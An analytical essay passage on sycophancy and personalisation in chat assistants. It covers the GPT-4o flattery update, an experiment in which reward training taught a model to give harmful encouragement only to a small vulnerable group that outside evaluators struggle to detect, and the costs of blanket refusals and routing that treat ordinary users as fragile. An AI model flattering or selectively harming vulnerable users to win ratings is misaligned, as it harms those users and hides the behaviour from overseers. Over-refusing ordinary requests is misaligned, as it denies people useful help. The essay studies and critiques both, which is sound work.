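The simulated users were also much simpler than real people. A real user might reward encouragement on a bad evening and complain about it the next morning. Companies also combine ratings with many other reward signals, as OpenAI did, and those signals might outweigh the gain from pleasing a small group. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted harm under conditions that favor it, but it doesn't show that any commercial assistant has learned to do this.

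The researchers simulated users because repeatedly training a model on real users' ratings would have been expensive and, for conversations about drug abuse or violence, possibly unethical. They argue that the result matters even if only a small fraction of people give ratings like the simulated ones. This is reasonable, since the model learned to target 2% of users as readily as a larger group, and the researchers saw little sign that the effect would disappear below 2%.

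### One disposition or two

The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic with everyone, whereas the model in the experiment learned to behave differently with different users. That made GPT-4o's problem much easier to notice. Even users who were not at risk from the flattery found it ridiculous or unsettling, and OpenAI acted within days. If only 2% of users had received harmful encouragement, they would have given it a thumbs-up, and the other 98% would have had nothing to complain about.

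A model that agrees with everyone can seem to target vulnerable people, because it confirms a delusion only when someone expresses one, so its worst replies go to the people with the most dangerous beliefs. To find out whether a model has learned to treat those people differently, a developer would have to keep the request the same and change only the details about the user. OpenAI's statements describe no such test of the April update.

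A paid annotator usually gives a model no personal information, so the model can learn only what pleases annotators in general. If a model has memory, a user's earlier conversations may reveal that he is lonely, easily persuaded or afraid of illness, and his ratings then show what pleases someone like him. Williams and colleagues warn that combining feedback with memory could teach a model harmful behavior that appears only with particular users. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

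Outside researchers would struggle to find such behavior. In the experiment, a language model judge could recognize the most blatant harmful replies, but only in conversations like those used in training. For a commercial assistant, the developer holds the training conversations, and an outside evaluator who invents test users may never include the detail that triggers the behavior.

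## How an assistant can act without knowing the user's state

An assistant often has to reply before anyone can tell whether the user is vulnerable, but it can still choose well if it has a rough idea of how likely that is. With the payoffs of the mole example (+1 for an ordinary user and −15 for a vulnerable one), reassuring everyone was worse than reassuring no one when more than 1 in 16 users were vulnerable. The same threshold applies to a single user, so the assistant should not reassure someone whose chance of being vulnerable exceeds 6.25%.

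### Acting on a flag that is usually wrong

Suppose 2% of the people who ask about moles are vulnerable, and the developer has a detector for signs of compulsive asking. It flags 80% of vulnerable users (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of ordinary users unflagged (its specificity). These numbers are invented too. Among 10,000 users, the detector would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
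|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 160 | 40 |
| Ordinary users | 490 | 9,310 |
| Share who are vulnerable | 24.6% | 0.4% |

Flagged users are well above the threshold and unflagged users are well below it, so the assistant should give flagged users the alternative and reassure everyone else. Three in four flagged users did not need the change. These 490 ordinary users lose 1 unit each, while the 160 vulnerable users avoid 15 units of harm each, or 2,400 in total. Mean welfare is +0.87 with this policy, compared with +0.68 if the assistant reassures everyone and +0.98 if it knows each user's state.

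This calculation assumes that the alternative does ordinary users no harm. But someone who noticed a mole this morning might be annoyed, or more worried, when a chatbot declines to give an opinion. If the alternative leaves an ordinary user worse off by *c* units, the threshold becomes (1 + *c*)/(16 + *c*). When *c* is 1, the threshold is 11.8%, and the assistant should still switch for flagged users. When *c* is 4, the threshold is 25%, just above a flagged user's 24.6% chance of being vulnerable, so the assistant should ignore the flag. Improving the alternative can therefore help as much as improving the detector.

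If ordinary users lose nothing from the alternative, even a fairly weak sign can justify switching. Starting from a 2% chance that the user is vulnerable, the sign has to be only about 3.3 times as common among vulnerable users as among ordinary ones. If vulnerable users are twice as likely as ordinary users to ask again after each answer, two repeats are enough, because they are four times as common among vulnerable users. Reassurance is also less useful to an ordinary user who repeats a question, because they already have the answer.

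### The same cautious reply for everyone

The simplest policy is to give everyone the alternative. It requires no information about users and singles nobody out. It works well when ordinary users lose little from the switch. Emotional debriefing, for example, had no measurable benefit for the less distressed survivors.

In the mole example, this policy would bring mean welfare down to 0, because 9,800 people would miss out on a useful answer to protect 200. Wang and colleagues similarly object that refusing every question about food, exercise or appearance could treat ordinary concerns as signs of illness and deny people useful guidance.

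A developer could limit the cautious rule to products whose users are often vulnerable. In an app for people with OCD, far more than 6.25% of those asking about a mole would probably be at risk, so the assistant would not need a detector.

### Inferring the user's state

In an ordinary chatbot, the assistant could instead look for clues in the conversation. For example, people with eating disorders may write about feeling guilty after meals or anxious about eating with others. The models that Wang and colleagues tested often missed such clues, and they gave less safe answers to heavier users than to thin ones. Because errors like these would affect some groups more than others, a detector with good average accuracy could still fail a particular group.

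The assistant also needs a memory of earlier chats to notice that someone is opening a new chat for each question about a mole, and storing them raises a privacy problem.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the person. According to an iFeng article about the study, *你的 AI 正在偷偷记住你* (2026), the researchers identified users' requests by words such as "remember" and "save," so they may have missed requests phrased in other ways.

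According to iFeng, OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. Yet 7% of the memories contained data that European law specially protects, and 61% of that data concerned health, which is about 4% of all the memories.

A note that someone asks about moles every day is health information. If ChatGPT followed OpenAI's policy strictly, it would not retain the pattern that could reveal compulsive asking. A less intrusive design might count similar questions over the past day and then delete the count, without recording that the user seems to have OCD.

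Zannettou also proposes a tool that warns people when a message could lead to a sensitive inference and suggests a safer wording. This would give people more control, but it could also remove clues that an assistant could use to protect them. Someone recovering from anorexia who accepted the new wording might look to the assistant like any other dieter.

Inferring a user's state carries a further risk if developers also train on users' ratings. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model used clues to identify vulnerable users and gave them the harmful encouragement they rewarded.

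### Asking the user

An assistant could ask users about their state instead of guessing. Suppose each question lowers a person's welfare by 0.1 units through lost time and irritation. Asking all 10,000 users would lower total welfare by 1,000 units, but asking only the 650 flagged users would lower it by 65. If everyone answered accurately, the 490 ordinary users among those flagged would get reassurance after all, and mean welfare would rise from +0.87 to +0.91.

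The gain from asking depends on accurate answers, because a vulnerable user loses 15 units if their answer leads the assistant to reassure them. If more than about 18% of the flagged vulnerable users gave such answers, asking would be worse than switching to the alternative. This could easily happen, since someone may not know they have OCD, or may deny it because they badly want to hear that the mole is harmless.

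"Has the mole changed since a doctor last looked at it?" is a better question than "Do you have OCD?" Users can answer the first question without recognizing a disorder in themselves, and the answer matters for anyone's health. But a person whose doubt keeps returning may feel unsure each time whether the mole has changed, so the question will not always distinguish the two kinds of user.

Chatbots already differ in how they respond to distress. Chu and colleagues estimated that when users described inner distress, such as feeling worthless, GPT-4.1 was about 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give practical advice or help. Replika consistently asked follow-up questions. The two chatbots had different users, so the chatbots alone may not explain the difference. GPT-4.1 asked distressed users questions less often over time even though it could remember their earlier sessions,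 so memory alone evidently does not make a chatbot ask more.

### Replies that suit both people

Sometimes one reply can serve both a person who noticed a mole this morning and a person who has been asking about one all day. For example, the assistant could say, "That sounds like an ordinary mole. It's worth seeing a doctor if it changes in size, shape or color. You don't need to keep checking it today, and asking me again won't make the answer more certain." This answers an ordinary user's question and gives an anxious user a reason to stop checking and asking.

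Suppose this reply is worth +0.9 to an ordinary user, who has to read a little more, and −2 to a vulnerable user, who still gets some reassurance. Giving it to everyone produces a mean welfare of +0.84, almost as high as with the detector, and the assistant doesn't have to identify who is vulnerable.

The evidence for such replies is indirect. In Petrie and colleagues' study, patients who were prepared for a normal result stayed reassured longer, but perhaps not the most anxious ones. A person with OCD might also hear only "an ordinary mole".

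Adding a warning to an otherwise unchanged answer is not enough. When Wang and colleagues graded answers about eating disorders, they did not accept that a disclaimer made up for harmful advice. A person recovering from anorexia can skip the final sentence about seeing a professional and follow the diet above it.

### Describing the behavior more precisely

Since one reply can suit both people, reversals may come from describing behavior too loosely. "Reassure people" may help one user and harm another, but "answer a new question accurately, and don't keep repeating the answer" might be good for both. Validation can be made more precise in the same way by separating feelings from beliefs, and agreement in quarrels by judging each action on the facts. If a precise enough rule is good for everyone, the assistant can follow it without knowing who is asking.

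Describing the behavior more precisely solves the problem only if the description depends on something the assistant can observe, such as whether the user already asked the same question in the chat. "Reassure only the people whom reassurance helps" is good for everyone by definition, but an assistant can't follow it without knowing the user's state.

The argument fails when two people send identical messages and need different answers. A man whose doctor has told him to lose weight and a teenager recovering from anorexia might both ask, as their first message, how often to weigh themselves. The right answer depends on their medical histories, so describing the answer more precisely would not help. A reply that covers both cases, with a warning for people recovering from eating disorders, could reduce the harm, but only if the teenager recognizes that the warning applies to her.

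Even the rule against repetition has exceptions. A man with a failing memory could send the same forty messages about his mole as the person with OCD, asking every hour because he has forgotten the answer. Telling him that he has already asked could embarrass him, while repeating the answer might calm him without feeding a compulsion.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution explaining how it wants its model Claude to behave and why. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Its examples mostly concern people who might use an answer to hurt others. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and help with others even if most senders mean harm, because the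 answer would let them do little damage. The mole calculation applies the same reasoning to people whom the answer itself might harm.

Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider people's long-term well-being. It regards enabling unhealthy patterns as harmful, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. This guidance describes the dilemma of the forty-first request well but doesn't resolve it.

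OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it updated on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the Spec's principles and rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

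In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to an overlooked fact or a chance to reconsider. It can mention the fact or suggest reconsidering, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI's example is a person who might regret sending an angry email.

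In the mole case, this would let the model point out that the user already has an answer and that asking again doesn't seem to be helping. If the user still wanted reassurance, the model would normally give it. The user would therefore make the final decision when the urge to ask was strongest.

An agreement made on a calm day might not hold when the user is anxious. Under the previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user's later instruction overrode an earlier one it contradicted, and Mowshowitz reports that the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged. "Tell me again that it isn't cancer" could therefore cancel "don't keep reassuring me about moles." The model would still have good reason to mention the agreement first, because the user had made that decision. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives the model little guidance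 in hard cases. A conflict between a user's calm and anxious instructions would be a useful example to add.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that, under the Model Spec's new section on context, the model should not use information about someone "merely because it is available." It should distinguish what users said from what it inferred, and state its assumption or ask when the matter is unclear or sensitive. Explicit instructions take priority over preferences inferred from context.

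The same section sets a standard that no imperfect detector can fully meet. KIberblick reports that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. In the mole example, 490 of the 650 flagged users would have received a better answer without it. An assistant could meet this standard more easily by asking the user or giving a reply that suits both groups.

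OpenAI also addresses sycophancy. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask the model to take a particular side, but it should not infer that they want this from what it thinks they would like to hear. These rules are goals, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

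### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT handles users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3, 2025 update to the default model, which the company developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The update aimed to help ChatGPT recognize distress, respond with care and guide people toward help from others. OpenAI reports that it reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior by 65–80%. This is a large improvement in judged safety, but it does not show whether distressed users were better off or whether the extra care made answers less useful to everyone else.

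In a related blog post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

Because these conditions are rare, even a good detector would mostly flag the wrong people. If 0.07% of users have signs of psychosis or mania, the detector from the mole example would be right about only 1.1% of the people it flagged. That is far below the 6.25% needed to justify switching under the mole payoffs. To reach that threshold with the same sensitivity, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of ordinary users, instead of 5%.

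A flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still be useful if the response to it is gentle. Suppose that acknowledging a user's fear without confirming his suspicion does 0.1 units of harm to an ordinary user, while confirming the suspicion still does 15 units of harm to a vulnerable one. The threshold for switching then falls to about 0.7%, which is below the 1% chance that the flag is right, so the assistant should switch. The same flag would not justify ending the conversation or calling the police, which could seriously harm an ordinary user.

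In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would begin routing some sensitive conversations, such as those where it detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. This could happen even if the user had chosen a different model. Routing lets a developer reserve a slower, more careful model for the conversations that seem to need it, without changing the answers everyone else gets.

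### People who object to being treated as fragile

Users who had chosen GPT-4o soon complained that ChatGPT was routing them to another model during emotional conversations. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT at OpenAI, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked. Disclosing the model made the system more open, but it did not address the complaint that adults had chosen one model and received another.

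These users had a reasonable point. A woman who writes about her father's death may be grieving in an ordinary way and want to continue the conversation. If the chatbot suddenly changes its tone and gives her a crisis number, she may feel that it has mistaken her sadness for an illness. The calculations above should count this as a harm, which grows if the detector makes the same mistake every time she mentions him.

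Telling users about a suspected disorder could be worse. If the assistant told every flagged user in the mole example that they might have OCD, it would be wrong for about three in four of them. It could describe the pattern instead: "You've asked about this mole eleven times today, and nothing you've told me has changed my answer." This description doesn't depend on the user's state, and the user can dispute it if it is wrong. It also explains why the assistant is behaving differently without diagnosing the user.

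Users can also have some control over these safeguards. Anthropic's constitution lets them tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec made many defaults easy to override, partly to avoid paternalism, but allowed the company to set firmer rules based on characteristics such as age. Age-based rules are simpler to explain than a hidden judgment about someone's mental health, though they restrict many teenagers who are not vulnerable and fail to cover many vulnerable adults.

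Resentment can also make the safeguards less effective. If people with OCD find that mentioning an obsession triggers a warning or a switch to a different model, they may leave it out next time, and the assistant will have less information it can use to protect them.
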